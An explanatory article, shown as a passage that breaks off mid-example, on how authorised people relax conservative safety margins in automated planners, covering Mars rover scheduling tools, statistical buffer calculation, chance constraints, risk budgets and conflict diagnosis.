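# Human override of conservative safety margins in AI planning systems

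## Planning margins and what overriding one means

An automated planner is software that chooses or schedules actions under constraints. Its inputs are a description of the present situation, a list of tasks, and the rules and resources that limit the work. Its output is a plan, usually a set of actions with times attached. The plan relies on forecasts, such as how long a drive will take or how cold the night will be. Because forecasts can be wrong, the planner keeps a safety margin, which is a reserve of something like time, battery charge, or distance from an obstacle. Sometimes the margin is larger than conditions require and gets in the way of useful or urgent work. A person with the authority to do so can then override the margin by temporarily lowering it.

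NASA used a planner called MAPGEN for the two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. John Bresina and three colleagues described it in the proceedings of the 2005 *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. For each Martian day, or sol, scientists asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its time or energy would go unused. Engineers added tasks such as testing a heater. MAPGEN fitted in as many of these observations and tasks as the rover's resources and the flight rules (the standing rules for operating it safely) would allow. Staff then turned the resulting activity plan for the next sol into low-level commands.

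Planning of this kind is a traditional branch of AI, but MAPGEN, like many planners in use today, relied on search and reasoning over constraints rather than a model trained on data. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the Perseverance rover, describes the rover's scheduler as a greedy algorithm, which finds a good slot for one activity and then moves on to the next without revisiting earlier choices. Some planners combine learned models with other methods. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner, run on a self-driving heavy truck, that optimises its path mathematically and uses learned models to predict what other vehicles will do. Some of the older procedures for relaxing a margin come from industries with no AI planner, including nuclear power. They are useful as procedures but are not evidence about AI.

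### Limit, margin and base value

Suppose a van must reach a hospital pharmacy before it closes at 17:00. The closing time is the limit, after which the delivery fails. The depot's software forecasts a 60-minute trip, so the van could leave at 16:00 if the forecast were perfect, but the software requires it to leave by 15:30. The extra thirty minutes are the margin. If the depot's manager has approved thirty minutes as the standing figure for afternoon runs, that is also the base value.

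A parcel turns up late. Waiting for it means the van leaves at 15:45 and, if the forecast holds, arrives at 16:45. The planner would send the van without the parcel because that arrival leaves less than the usual thirty-minute margin. An authorized dispatcher cuts the margin to fifteen minutes for this trip only, and the van waits. The manager may also have set a minimum margin, perhaps ten minutes, that no dispatcher can go below.

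In real systems, it is harder to tell how much of a limit is margin. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) explains the lowest permitted battery level on Beagle 2, a small Mars lander. At nightfall the battery had to hold enough charge to run the heater until morning and still reach the next communications session. For the later rovers, Bresina and colleagues mention a separate wish for the battery to end the plan above some preferred level as well as above its minimum. If a planner stores a single figure for "minimum charge", people can't tell from it how much keeps the electronics from freezing and how much is caution. NIST, the US standards institute, lists a definition of margins as allowances for uncertainties and risks, and only that allowance is open to an override. The margin is conservative when it exceeds what the accepted risk requires under present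 conditions, so a thirty-minute margin can be conservative in clear weather and about right in fog.

### Other ways to intervene

The dispatcher had other options, none of which is an override in the sense used here. She could stop the system and keep the van in the yard. She could reject the plan and ask for another, but the next plan would have the same thirty-minute margin. She could take manual control and tell the driver when to leave, in which case the planner's margin would no longer apply and she would decide how cautious to be. Or she could correct an input. If the software still lists a road closure that ended yesterday, removing it might bring the forecast down to 45 minutes, and the van could wait for the parcel and keep the full thirty-minute margin.

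MAPGEN offered three of these. Scientists and mission specialists criticised each plan at an approval meeting and could refuse it. Staff could drag an activity to a new time by hand, but the software allowed only times that satisfied every constraint. They could also edit the day's scientific constraints, such as keeping atmospheric measurements at least 30 minutes apart. These edits changed the scientists' requests but not the flight rules. The truck planner of Huang and colleagues is an example of stopping. When no plan fits within its remaining risk limit, it brakes as hard as it can, without a person relaxing anything.

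Correcting an input can become an override more easily than the others can. A dispatcher who lacks the right to change the margin can enter 45 minutes for a road she knows takes 60. The software will then show a 30-minute margin when the real margin is 15 minutes, and the log will contain no record of an override.

### What an overlarge margin costs

The ground team for Curiosity, the Mars rover that preceded Perseverance, gave each activity a fixed start time and a duration long enough that an overrun would cancel later work in fewer than one plan in a hundred. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that command sequences therefore finished more than 20 per cent early on average, and the rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next start time. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) notes that Curiosity's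 driving margins, including those on tilt and wheel slip, also tended to be cautious enough to slow long drives.

A large enough safety margin prevents a system from completing its task. A drone that plans for any human movement at any moment can only keep backing away from people. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) uses this example to argue for letting designers narrow the range of human movements a robot must plan for.

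Waiting can also do harm. If the late parcel holds a drug that a patient needs that evening, the thirty minutes protect the rest of the load but harm the patient. The robotaxis that stalled in December 2025 stopped in traffic, where standing still is not necessarily safe. Even a machine with nobody near it uses energy while it waits. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a solar-assisted rover, includes a separate energy budget for holding position because a stationary rover still drains its battery.

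British safety law takes into account the risks that protective measures create. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace regulator, gives the example of scaffold fans, the sloping screens that catch falling objects before they hit passers-by. Workers have to climb up to fit them. If the risk to those workers, properly controlled, is still greater than the risk to the public that the fans would prevent, HSE advises leaving the fans off. This guidance is about physical safeguards, not delay, so it applies here only by analogy. But it does mean that whether more protection reduces harm has to be judged case by case, and a planner that counts only the hazard its margin was built for cannot make that judgment.

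### Better information, or more accepted risk

Much of the subject depends on why someone wants the margin cut. Suppose the depot's records show that one afternoon trip in a hundred overruns its forecast by more than thirty minutes. With a thirty-minute margin, the van misses closing time once in a hundred trips, and the manager has accepted that rate. One per cent is the depot's risk bound, the highest probability of failure a plan may have.

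Now the dispatcher gets a live traffic feed, and with its help only one trip in a hundred overruns by more than fifteen minutes. She can cut the margin to fifteen minutes without changing the accepted risk, because the van will still be late once in a hundred trips. Without the feed, she might make the same cut because somebody has decided that the parcel is worth the added risk. If one trip in twelve overran by more than fifteen minutes in the old records, the van would then be about eight times as likely to arrive at a locked door.

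The planner receives the same instruction in both cases, but the evidence behind it should be quite different. In the first case, an engineer can settle whether the feed is accurate and whether it reduces the particular uncertainty that the thirty minutes were there to cover. In the second, traffic data doesn't help, because the questions are what the benefit is worth, who suffers if things go wrong and whether they have agreed to it. NASA defines acceptable risk as risk that the programme, its governing authority and its customers, among others, understand and agree to. The same division appears in planning software. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013) proposes planners that reach their goal with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and leaves it to the user to supply ε, the tolerated chance of failure. A planner can work out how large a margin a given ε requires, but not what ε should be. The two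 kinds of request should therefore often go to different authorisers, though in a small depot one person may fill both roles.

Nuclear regulation offers a well-documented case of the first kind, though it doesn't involve AI. When most American plants calculated whether emergency cooling would cope with a loss of coolant, they had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power. The extra 2 per cent allowed for error in measuring power, which operators infer partly from the flow of feedwater. After better flowmeters became available, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a rule, *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), that let plants assume less than 102 per cent if they could justify it.

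Before it could do that, the NRC had to find out what the 2 per cent was for. The old wording referred to "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggested there were others. The staff reviewed the hearings of the early 1970s and found no reason for the figure. The Commission concluded that measurement error was the sole basis, and NRC staff told the commissioners that other safety analyses using the 102 per cent figure did not expressly rely on it to provide distance from a safety limit. The Commission's conclusion was a reasonable inference, but a recorded reason would have made the search unnecessary. The Commission also relied on the much larger conservative assumptions elsewhere in the calculation, and it claimed that the rule "does not significantly affect plant risk", which is slightly weaker than saying that risk stays the same.

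Information that seems better can also prove less accurate than claimed. In January 2004 the NRC let the Fort Calhoun plant raise its thermal power from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts based on improved measurement. Westinghouse, the nuclear supplier, then told the plant's owner that the new flowmeter might be inaccurate. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the licence was back at 1,500 megawatts by 14 May, before the plant had used the increase.

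Nobody has to override a margin when the planner receives the new information directly. Perseverance's onboard planner uses the rover's actual temperatures and battery charge, whereas the ground team had to rely on cautious predictions. If the day is warmer than forecast, the planner starts heating an instrument later. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports 384 plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025. In an informal analysis of roughly the last 300 of those sols, activities that run only if resources are left over added about 7.7 per cent to the planned work. These figures come from the laboratory that built the planner, where Chien works.

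### Relaxing and tightening are not mirror images

Increasing a margin moves the plan further from the limit, so the plan stays within the risk someone has already accepted. If a dispatcher worried about the weather adds ten minutes unnecessarily, a parcel arrives late, but if she is wrong to remove ten minutes, the whole load may miss closing time. In other settings, the loss may be a rover or a life. Procedures therefore tend to require reasons only for reducing a margin. Under the NRC's rule, a plant may keep the old 2 per cent margin without explanation, but it must justify anything smaller and obtain a licence amendment before it can raise its power.

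HSE's approach also favours safety. Employers must reduce risk "as low as is reasonably practicable", and they may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. They may relax a control when circumstances change, provided the risk still meets that test. A less protective option does not pass merely because it is cheaper. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors that HSE has since withdrawn, called relaxation exceptional and gave two examples: evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people exposed. In both examples the risk has fallen or was overestimated, so neither involves accepting more risk for a benefit.

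Still, "tighter is safer" holds only for one margin at a time, because tightening one can shrink another. The padded durations on Curiosity protected against overruns but used battery charge, because the rover had to stay awake through the padding. On Perseverance, cautious preheating often took the SHERLOC instrument past its ideal temperature, which wasted energy and made measurements worse. A person who tightens one margin should at least see which others shrink.

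### The stages of an override

An override that runs its full course goes through seven stages.

1. Someone with authority over the system sets the margin, and the approved figure becomes its base value.
2. The margin blocks a plan. The *Zephyron* design, for example, throws out any route on which the battery would dip into its reserve at any point, even if later sunshine would refill it.
3. Someone finds out which margin did the blocking and asks to relax it. Perseverance's ground staff have a tool for the first half of this, Crosscheck, which can show that an activity failed to get a place because it would have taken the energy below its minimum (*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020)).
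4. An authoriser, who may or may not be the person asking, approves or refuses. Approval can carry a compensating measure, an added precaution such as lower speed or closer watching for as long as the margin is relaxed.
5. The planner applies the temporary value, which cannot go below the floor, and plans again.
6. The override ends at its expiry, a time or event at which it lapses without anyone having to act. Or something newer explicitly replaces it, whether another override, a new plan or a revised base value; this is supersession.
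7. People review what happened and ask whether the base value is still right.

MAPGEN's users ran into the gap between the second stage and the fifth. They sometimes wanted to work for a while with a plan that broke a rule, but the software did not allow it. The team designed a way to switch rules off and on again, but Bresina and colleagues report that they never got the chance to build it. Operators did have a "super-move", which let them drag one activity past another that could not run at the same time. It suspended only the planner's arbitrary choice of which came first, and only until the move was complete.

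## How planners calculate their margins

An authoriser needs to know how a margin was calculated before approving a cut to it. A thirty-minute margin for a road journey might come from a statistical calculation or from somebody's memory of the worst day on that road. Every method assumes something about how forecasts go wrong, and a change in conditions can make that assumption false without changing the margin shown on the screen.

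For example, a shorter run from the same depot has a single leg that takes 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 minutes. The standard deviation measures how widely trip times vary around their average. The planner forecasts 40 minutes and adds a buffer of b minutes, which is the margin. The manager accepts a 5 per cent chance that the van arrives late.

### Fixed figures and worst cases

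The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as "add 30 minutes to every trip". Suppose a van's trip times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The margin is then three standard deviations, and the van is late about once in 740 trips. If roadworks raise the standard deviation to 20 minutes, the same margin leaves the van late about once in 15 trips, even though nobody has overridden it.

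A worst-case bound starts from the longest trip anyone considers possible:

b = T_max − 40

If T_max is 85 minutes, the buffer is 45 minutes. The van is then certain to be on time as long as no trip takes more than 85 minutes. But the bound doesn't show how often trips come close to 85 minutes, so an authoriser can't use it to work out how much more likely the van would be to arrive late if the buffer were cut to 35 minutes.

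*Chance-constrained Static Schedules for Temporally Probabilistic Plans* (Fang, Wang and Williams, 2022) discusses schedulers that give each uncertain duration a lowest and a highest value. Such a scheduler rejects a timetable that fails for even one combination of values in those ranges, however unlikely. The field has no objective method for choosing the ranges, and many real uncertainties have no natural maximum.

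### A buffer of k standard deviations

A planner that has an estimate of the spread can scale the buffer to it:

b = kσ

For normally distributed trip times, k = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε), where ε is the tolerated chance of being late and Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is the number of standard deviations above the average that only a fraction ε of trips exceed. When ε is 5 per cent, k is 1.645 and the buffer is 16.4 minutes.

The normal formula assumes a symmetric distribution, but journey times tend to have a long tail on one side, because a van can finish a 40-minute leg an hour late but not an hour early. Suppose the leg always takes at least 30 minutes, and the delay beyond that follows an exponential distribution (many short delays and a few long ones) with an average of 10 minutes. The average trip is still 40 minutes and the standard deviation is still 10, so the formula gives the same buffers as before, which are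 now too small.

Cantelli's inequality avoids the question of shape. For any distribution with the stated average and standard deviation,

P(T − 40 ≥ b) ≤ σ² / (σ² + b²)

where T is the trip time. Setting the right-hand side equal to ε gives b = σ√((1 − ε)/ε), which is 43.6 minutes for 5 per cent.

| Accepted risk | Buffer from the normal formula | Real risk with that buffer on the long-tailed leg | Buffer from Cantelli's inequality |
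|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.4 min | 7.1% | 43.6 min |
| 1% | 23.3 min | 3.6% | 99.5 min |
| 0.1% | 30.9 min | 1.7% | 316.1 min |

The normal formula becomes less accurate as the accepted risk gets smaller. At 5 per cent, the real risk differs from the intended one by less than half, but at 0.1 per cent it is about seventeen times the intended one. Safety-critical systems usually work with small risks, where the error is large. Cantelli's margins are safe but soon become too large to use as the accepted risk falls, since few depots could add five hours to a 40-minute trip.

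Some legs justify that much caution. For example, a leg might cross a swing bridge that is open for a ship on one trip in twenty. On those trips the van takes 43.6 minutes longer than average, and on the rest it takes 2.3 minutes less. The average is again 40 minutes and the standard deviation 10, but the normal formula's 1 per cent buffer of 23.3 minutes would be too short whenever the bridge was open, so the van would be late on 5 per cent of trips.

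Cantelli's inequality still depends on having the right average and standard deviation. If the standard deviation rises to 20 minutes, a 43.6-minute buffer guarantees only that the van is late on at most 17.4 per cent of trips.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint puts the accepted risk into the planning problem itself:

P(T ≤ D) ≥ 1 − ε

where D is the time available. With normal errors the planner can replace this by the ordinary condition 40 + kσ ≤ D, so for a single leg the buffer is the same 16.4 minutes. What differs is the figure that the software stores, which is now a risk instead of a number of minutes.

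Suppose a traffic feed cuts the standard deviation from 10 minutes to 5. The planner reduces the buffer to 8.2 minutes, and the risk stays at 5 per cent. If a dispatcher cuts the buffer to 8.2 minutes without such a feed, the standard deviation is still 10 and the risk rises to about 21 per cent. Software that stores only the buffer in minutes records 8.2 in both cases. A chance-constrained planner records better information as a lower σ and more accepted risk as a higher ε. This distinction helps only if somebody checks σ, since a false σ hides an override just as a false trip time does.

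The p-Sulu planner, which Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013) describe in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, applies the idea to moving vehicles. It keeps the planned path away from each boundary by

m(δ) = σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ)

where σ is now the spread of the vehicle's predicted position in the direction of the boundary, and δ is the risk allowed at that boundary. In their example a small personal aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts by way of a scenic area. The passengers accept a 1 per cent chance of failing to make the stops as planned, but only a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Because these are two constraints with two bounds, a person could relax the first without touching the second.

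Other planners assign a penalty to failure and minimise the total expected cost. Ono and colleagues tested one on 100 simulated courses, each with an obstacle in a random place. With a penalty of 10, the chance of hitting the obstacle ranged from 9.6 per cent to 100 per cent, because on some courses going round it added more to the total cost than the penalty did. With a penalty of 100, the chance ranged from 0.9 to 12 per cent. Someone who overrides a penalty therefore can't tell beforehand how risky the next plan will be.

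### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the buffer from past forecast errors, with no formula for their distribution. For each of the last n trips, the software subtracts the forecast from the actual time. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes as its buffer the one in position

(n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 99 recorded trips and a 5 per cent risk, the margin is the 95th smallest error. It will usually be close to 16.4 minutes on a leg with normally distributed errors, and nearer 20 on the long-tailed leg.

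If the next trip's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old ones from smallest to largest, the chance that it lands above the 95th place is at most 5 in 100. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It means that the order of the trips makes no difference, so the next one comes from the same conditions as the rest.

The lower the accepted risk, the more past trips are needed to calculate the buffer. A buffer with a 1 per cent risk of being exceeded requires records of at least 99 trips, and one with a one-in-a-million risk requires at least 999,999. The method is therefore much easier to apply to late deliveries than to collisions.

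The 5 per cent is also an average over all trips. If one day in ten is foggy, the van could be late on 2 per cent of clear days and 32 per cent of foggy ones and still be late 5 per cent of the time overall. A dispatcher may have a good case for a smaller buffer on a clear day, but the current buffer is already far too small in fog.

When conditions change, past errors no longer show how far off the next estimate is likely to be. If the standard deviation doubles to 20 minutes, a van with a buffer of 16.4 minutes will be late on about 21 per cent of trips. If it falls to 5 minutes, the same buffer makes the van late about once in 2,000 trips, and the margin stays conservative until new records replace the old ones.

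Adaptive versions correct for this by changing the working value of ε after every trip:

next ε = current ε + γ(target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the buffer and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.05 and γ at 0.01, one miss lowers ε by 0.0095, which lengthens the next buffer, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Over a long run the share of misses approaches 5 per cent even if conditions keep shifting, but it can be higher in any given week, and the correction depends on some misses occurring. If a dispatcher cuts the buffer and the van is late, the software should count a miss only if the error also exceeded the buffer it had calculated. Otherwise every failed override would lengthen the buffer for later trips.

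### How separate margins accumulate

Suppose the van has five such legs, and the time each takes is independent of the others. Padding each leg by 23.3 minutes, for a 1 per cent risk per leg, adds about 116 minutes in total.

A single buffer at the end can be much smaller, because a slow leg is often followed by a quick one. When the legs are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up, so the standard deviation of the total is 10√5, or 22.4 minutes. Keeping the risk of a late return to 1 per cent then takes a buffer of about 52 minutes. The separate buffers are extremely cautious if only the van's return time matters, because the chance that the five legs use up all 116 minutes is about one in ten million.

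But the separate buffers also protect the stops along the way. If each leg ends at a pharmacy with its own closing time, padding every leg keeps the risk of arriving late at each one to 1 per cent. With one shared buffer at the end and the stops timetabled at their averages, the van is late at each intermediate stop half the time. At the fourth, it is more than 20 minutes late about one time in six. The drawback of separate buffers is idle time, because a van that must leave each stop at a fixed hour can't use the minutes it saved on one leg for the next. Curiosity's padded activity durations had the same drawback.

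The saving from sharing a buffer also depends on the delays being independent, and fog can slow all five legs together. In the extreme case, where every leg is late by the same amount, the standard deviation of the total is 50 minutes and the shared buffer has to be 116 minutes, the same as the separate buffers combined. A 52-minute buffer would then fail about 15 per cent of the time. Anyone merging several margins into one should first check whether a single cause could use them all up.

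Margins can also accumulate unnoticed when each stage adds its own. Suppose a mapping service quotes 50 minutes for the 40-minute leg, to be safe, and the planner treats that as an average and adds its own margin of 16.4 minutes. The van then has a total margin of 26.4 minutes and is late on about one trip in 250, although the manager had accepted one late trip in 20.

### Dividing one risk bound among many constraints

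The manager may care most about the whole round, and accept a 5 per cent chance that the van is late anywhere. Calculating that chance exactly is hard when there are many constraints. Planners usually rely on Boole's inequality, which puts the probability that at least one thing goes wrong at no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. If Δ is the bound for the whole plan and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the risks allowed at each stop, it is enough that

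δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ

Each δ then sets its own buffer. Five stops with a 1 per cent risk each satisfy a 5 per cent bound, and if the legs are independent, the actual risk of at least one late arrival is 4.9 per cent. The inequality also holds without independence, but it overstates the risk when failures coincide. If fog makes the van late at all five stops or none, the chance of a late arrival is 1 per cent, a fifth of the risk the manager accepted.

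The shares need not be equal. If the late parcel matters at one stop and the van would have time to spare at the other four, the planner can allow 4 per cent at the tight stop and 0.25 per cent at each of the others. The tight stop's buffer shrinks from 23.3 minutes to 17.5, the others grow to 28.1, and the bound for the round is still 5 per cent. Ono and colleagues explain this with the example of a racing driver, who should steer close to the wall at the corner, where it saves time, and keep well away from it on the straight.

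Reallocation of this kind can remove the need for an override. In an example from Fang and colleagues, an unmanned underwater vehicle needs at least 4 hours to reach a site on the seabed and 6½ hours to collect samples before an eruption. The scientists expect the eruption after 15 hours, with a standard deviation of 2½ hours, and accept a 5 per cent risk of running out of time. If they allow two standard deviations each way, they must plan for an eruption as early as 10 hours, half an hour before the vehicle can finish, and the planner finds no schedule. But a late eruption does no harm, so they can instead plan for one between 10½ hours and about 23 hours. That range still covers more than 95 per cent of cases, so the mission can go ahead within the accepted risk.

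However, reallocation moves risk from one place to another. In the delivery example, the patients served by the tight stop now face four times their previous risk. The formula counts a missed delivery the same at every pharmacy, so if one pharmacy is waiting for an urgent drug, somebody has to set a separate risk limit for that stop.

Planners have different ways of finding a good division of the allowed risk. P-Chekov, a planner for robot arms that Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018) present in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*, starts with equal shares and estimates the collision risk at each point along the path. It then moves unused allowance from points well under their limit to those over it. The method relies on errors being normally distributed and on a straight-line approximation describing the motion well near the planned path.

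P-Sulu optimises the shares of the risk together with the route. Ono and colleagues tested NIRA, the part of p-Sulu that plans routes round obstacles when the timetable is fixed. A simulated vehicle had to cross a square containing a randomly placed obstacle, with a risk bound of 1 per cent. They ran 100 cases and simulated each plan a million times to measure its real chance of failure. Plans that divided the risk equally failed 0.022 per cent of the time, which made them about 46 times safer than required. NIRA's plans failed 0.96 per cent of the time and used 8 per cent less control effort, but took an average of 55 seconds to compute, compared with 0.4 seconds for equal division. A third method, which estimated risk from 100 random samples, produced the plans that used the least control effort, but these failed 12.4 per cent of the time.

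NIRA's better version also accounted for the vehicle correcting its course along the way. Without corrections, position errors build up with every step, so the margins have to grow. Planning for the corrections reduced the cost in all 100 cases, though only by about 1 per cent on average. The simulated errors came from the same normal distribution that the planner assumed, so the test shows that the method divides risk well, but not how it performs when the distribution is wrong.

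Dividing the allowed risk equally can be too cautious to produce any timetable. In *Chance-Constrained Probabilistic Simple Temporal Problems*, Fang, Yu and Williams (2014) generated 1,800 car-sharing scheduling problems on a simplified map of Boston, with up to 20 cars and uncertain driving times. With a 10 per cent risk bound, equal shares solved none of them and optimised shares solved 161. Even a method that minimised risk with no upper limit solved only 186. Where this method and optimised shares both found a schedule, optimised shares finished the day's last scheduled activity 5 to 7 per cent earlier. For problems with no feasible schedule, other researchers have built schedulers that suggest which constraints to relax.

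Even well-chosen shares can leave a lot of unused margin. In another example from Fang and colleagues, an underwater vehicle must reach a volcano after it erupts but within two hours. The eruption comes 60 minutes into the day on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the trip takes 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2. For a 1 per cent risk, their planner has the vehicle leave after 57.8 minutes. If the two uncertainties are independent, combining them directly allows departure after about 52.5 minutes, and leaving at 57.8 carries a risk of only about 0.05 per cent. The planner was designed to reduce conservatism, but it has the five-leg problem too. It sets separate limits for a late eruption and a fast trip, although a slow trip often makes up for a late eruption.

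### Keeping a risk budget while replanning

A vehicle in traffic makes a new plan at least once a second and looks only a short way ahead each time. If each new plan may use the full risk bound, the total risk can exceed that bound. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves. A car can take each curve safely at 70 miles per hour. Taking the first at 100 or the second at 90 carries a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The bound for the whole track is 10 per cent, so doing both would exceed it.

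The first plan uses the full 10 per cent risk allowance on the first curve and takes the second slowly. If the car gets through the first curve safely, the planner makes a new plan with another 10 per cent and speeds up for the second. The total risk is 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10, or 19 per cent, although each plan was within the limit when the planner made it. In the worst case, a planner that looks N steps ahead can take N times the intended risk.

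Their remedy is Risk Budget receding-horizon planning. ("Receding horizon" is the usual name for planning a short way ahead, taking the first step and planning again.) The total allowance over T steps is

ρ₀ + δT

where ρ₀ is the opening budget and δ, in this formula, is a small amount added at each step. After choosing an action, the planner subtracts the action's collision risk, together with the risk of an emergency stop from wherever the action leaves the vehicle. On the racetrack, the first curve would use up the budget and the car would have to take the second at 70.

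A supervisor may want to top up an empty risk budget once the earlier danger has passed, but doing so raises the risk accepted for the whole journey. The racetrack planner reached 19 per cent in this way. An authoriser should treat a top-up as a decision to accept that higher risk.

Huang and colleagues ran two simulations of 1,000 trials per method. In the first, a vehicle met another turning left at a junction in a trailer yard, with a 1 per cent limit on collisions. The risk-budget planner collided in 1.0 per cent of trials. Ordinary replanning under a chance constraint collided in 0.1 per cent, so it was too cautious here, where there was only one risky moment and the racetrack problem could not arise. A more optimistic planner collided in 1.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues count that as breaking the limit, but a planner with a true collision rate of 1 per cent would have fifteen or more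 collisions in 1,000 trials about one time in twelve. The risk-budget planner was also only slightly more efficient than ordinary replanning, with a driving cost less than 1 per cent lower.

The second simulation is better evidence of the method's efficiency but barely tests its safety. It had three trucks, one with unknown intentions, and a limit of one collision in a million runs. The driving cost was 9.6 per cent lower than with ordinary replanning. No method had a collision, but 1,000 runs without one are compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, 3,000 times the limit. The claim that the method meets the limit therefore depends on the mathematical proof, which assumes accurate predictions of other vehicles and counts a stationary truck as safe even if something hits it. In the test on a real truck, all the obstacles were virtual, and the planner made three runs for each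 way the other vehicle might move. It used most of its budget at the turn, as intended.

Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, measure how much risk a finished plan carries. In their simulation, a robot drove among six pedestrians. The estimated collision probability never rose above 0.94 per cent when the planner had a 5 per cent bound, and it stayed below 4.6 per cent with a 10 per cent bound. A supervisor who raised the bound from 5 to 10 per cent would have seemed to accept twice the risk, but the estimated risk would still have been within the original 5 per cent.

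Their system does this without a supervisor. It runs planners with bounds of 5, 10 and 20 per cent side by side, estimates the risk of each plan, and uses the least cautious one whose estimate is below 5 per cent. Over 100 runs, the average trip took 16.1 seconds, compared with 18.2 for the 5 per cent planner alone, and the share of runs in which the robot froze for a time fell from 16 per cent to 5. In the hardest setting, with ten pedestrians who sometimes changed direction, the combined system had two collisions in 100 runs and the 5 per cent planner had one, too few to show which is safer. The risk estimate is the highest collision probability with any one pedestrian at any one moment of the plan, so the risk over a whole trip can be higher than 5 per cent.

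## How a planner finds the margin that blocks a plan

When a planner finds no plan, the cause is usually a combination of constraints. If the van waits for the late parcel and keeps its full margin, the plan has to allow until 17:15 for it to reach the pharmacy, which closes at 17:00. The departure time, the forecast, the margin and the closing time are all reasonable, but they can't all hold. The van could go if the drive or the margin were fifteen minutes shorter, or if the pharmacy stayed open fifteen minutes longer. Constraints like these form a minimal conflict, meaning that no plan satisfies all of them but dropping any one makes a plan possible.

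The dispatcher can work this out in her head, but planning a rover's day or a deep-sea dive can involve a hundred constraints. The constraint that blocks the plan may belong to a different task from the one that failed.

### Tracing a failed activity on Perseverance

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* points out that MAPGEN enforced its rules but did not explain why it couldn't produce what a user wanted. Perseverance's Crosscheck gives that explanation, and works with Copilot, the ground team's scheduler. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team was using Copilot for daily operations within weeks of the landing, with Crosscheck as part of the same system.

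Copilot is greedy, like the rover's own scheduler, and takes activities in order of priority, so one can fail because of an activity scheduled much earlier. Crosscheck looks for the earliest point at which the failed activity would not have fit. If the activity was fortieth in line, Crosscheck first tries it in twentieth place, with only the 19 highest-priority activities in the plan. If it fits there, Crosscheck tries the thirtieth place next, and otherwise the tenth. Halving the range each time finds the point in about six trials. The activity that Copilot placed just before that point directly conflicts with the one that failed.

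Crosscheck then looks for the constraints responsible, using the periods of the day when each constraint on the failed activity holds. If one constraint has no such period, it is responsible and the search ends. Otherwise the software compares constraints in pairs, then in threes, until it finds a combination with no period in common. In realistic plans it has never needed to combine more than three constraints.

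Many of these conflicts involve no safety margin. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes two activities that had to run at the same time but needed the same equipment. A science planner would drop or change that requirement to run together. In another case, an activity clashed with a radio session. The planner couldn't realistically move the session or change the rule about what may run during a session, but could widen the activity's start window.

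Energy shortages are harder to trace, because everything earlier in the day has drawn on the same battery. If an activity would take the charge below its minimum, the user can list everything that used energy earlier, largest first. The list also includes activities from before the battery was last full, even though they can't have caused the shortage. In one example from the developers, the two largest entries were heating the drive system (836 kilojoules) and heating the arm (583 kilojoules). Heating takes longer when Mars is colder, so moving a drive to a warmer hour might free enough energy for the failed activity. All the remedies the developers give for an energy shortage reschedule activities rather than lower the minimum charge.

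The evidence that Crosscheck helps comes from its developers, who held weekly test sessions with the science planners. Users could usually tell what to change from the failure notes alone, but those without a scheduling background didn't know terms such as "valid interval". The developers had no comparison group working without the tool. Crosscheck was still among the ground tools when Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) gave the talk *Simple Planner on Mars2020* at JPL. One of their lessons was that adding capability doesn't always improve software, because operators have to keep track of it all. The rover's software accepts more complicated links between activities than the ground tools let planners use.

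### Computing the cheapest relaxation

Crosscheck identifies the conflict but leaves people to find the remedy, and its developers deferred specific suggestions to later work. The Conflict-Directed Chance-constraint Relaxation (CDCR) method also computes the remedy and the resulting risk. Yu, Fang and Williams (2015) presented it in *Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation*, as part of an advisory system for oceanographers.

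In the paper's example, a scientist wants an underwater robot to sample a volcanic eruption on the sea floor. It is 8:00, and the eruption is forecast for 10:00, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 30 minutes. (The paper's text calls the 30 minutes a variance, but its figure gives a standard deviation, and the paper's results are correct only if the figure is right.) The robot needs at least 45 minutes to get there and must arrive before the eruption starts. It then needs 30 minutes for sampling and 45 for the return. The scientist wants it back within three hours, with less than a 5 per cent risk of breaking any of these requirements.

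The robot would be back by 11:00 only if the eruption started by 9:45, 15 minutes before the forecast time. The plan would fail about 70 per cent of the time.

CDCR begins by allocating the risk. It replaces the probability curve with a range of eruption times that the plan must handle, and counts any eruption outside that range as a failure. If it split the 5 per cent risk evenly between early and late eruptions, the range would run from 9:01 to 10:59. When several durations are uncertain, CDCR gives each its own range and adds up the risks of falling outside them.

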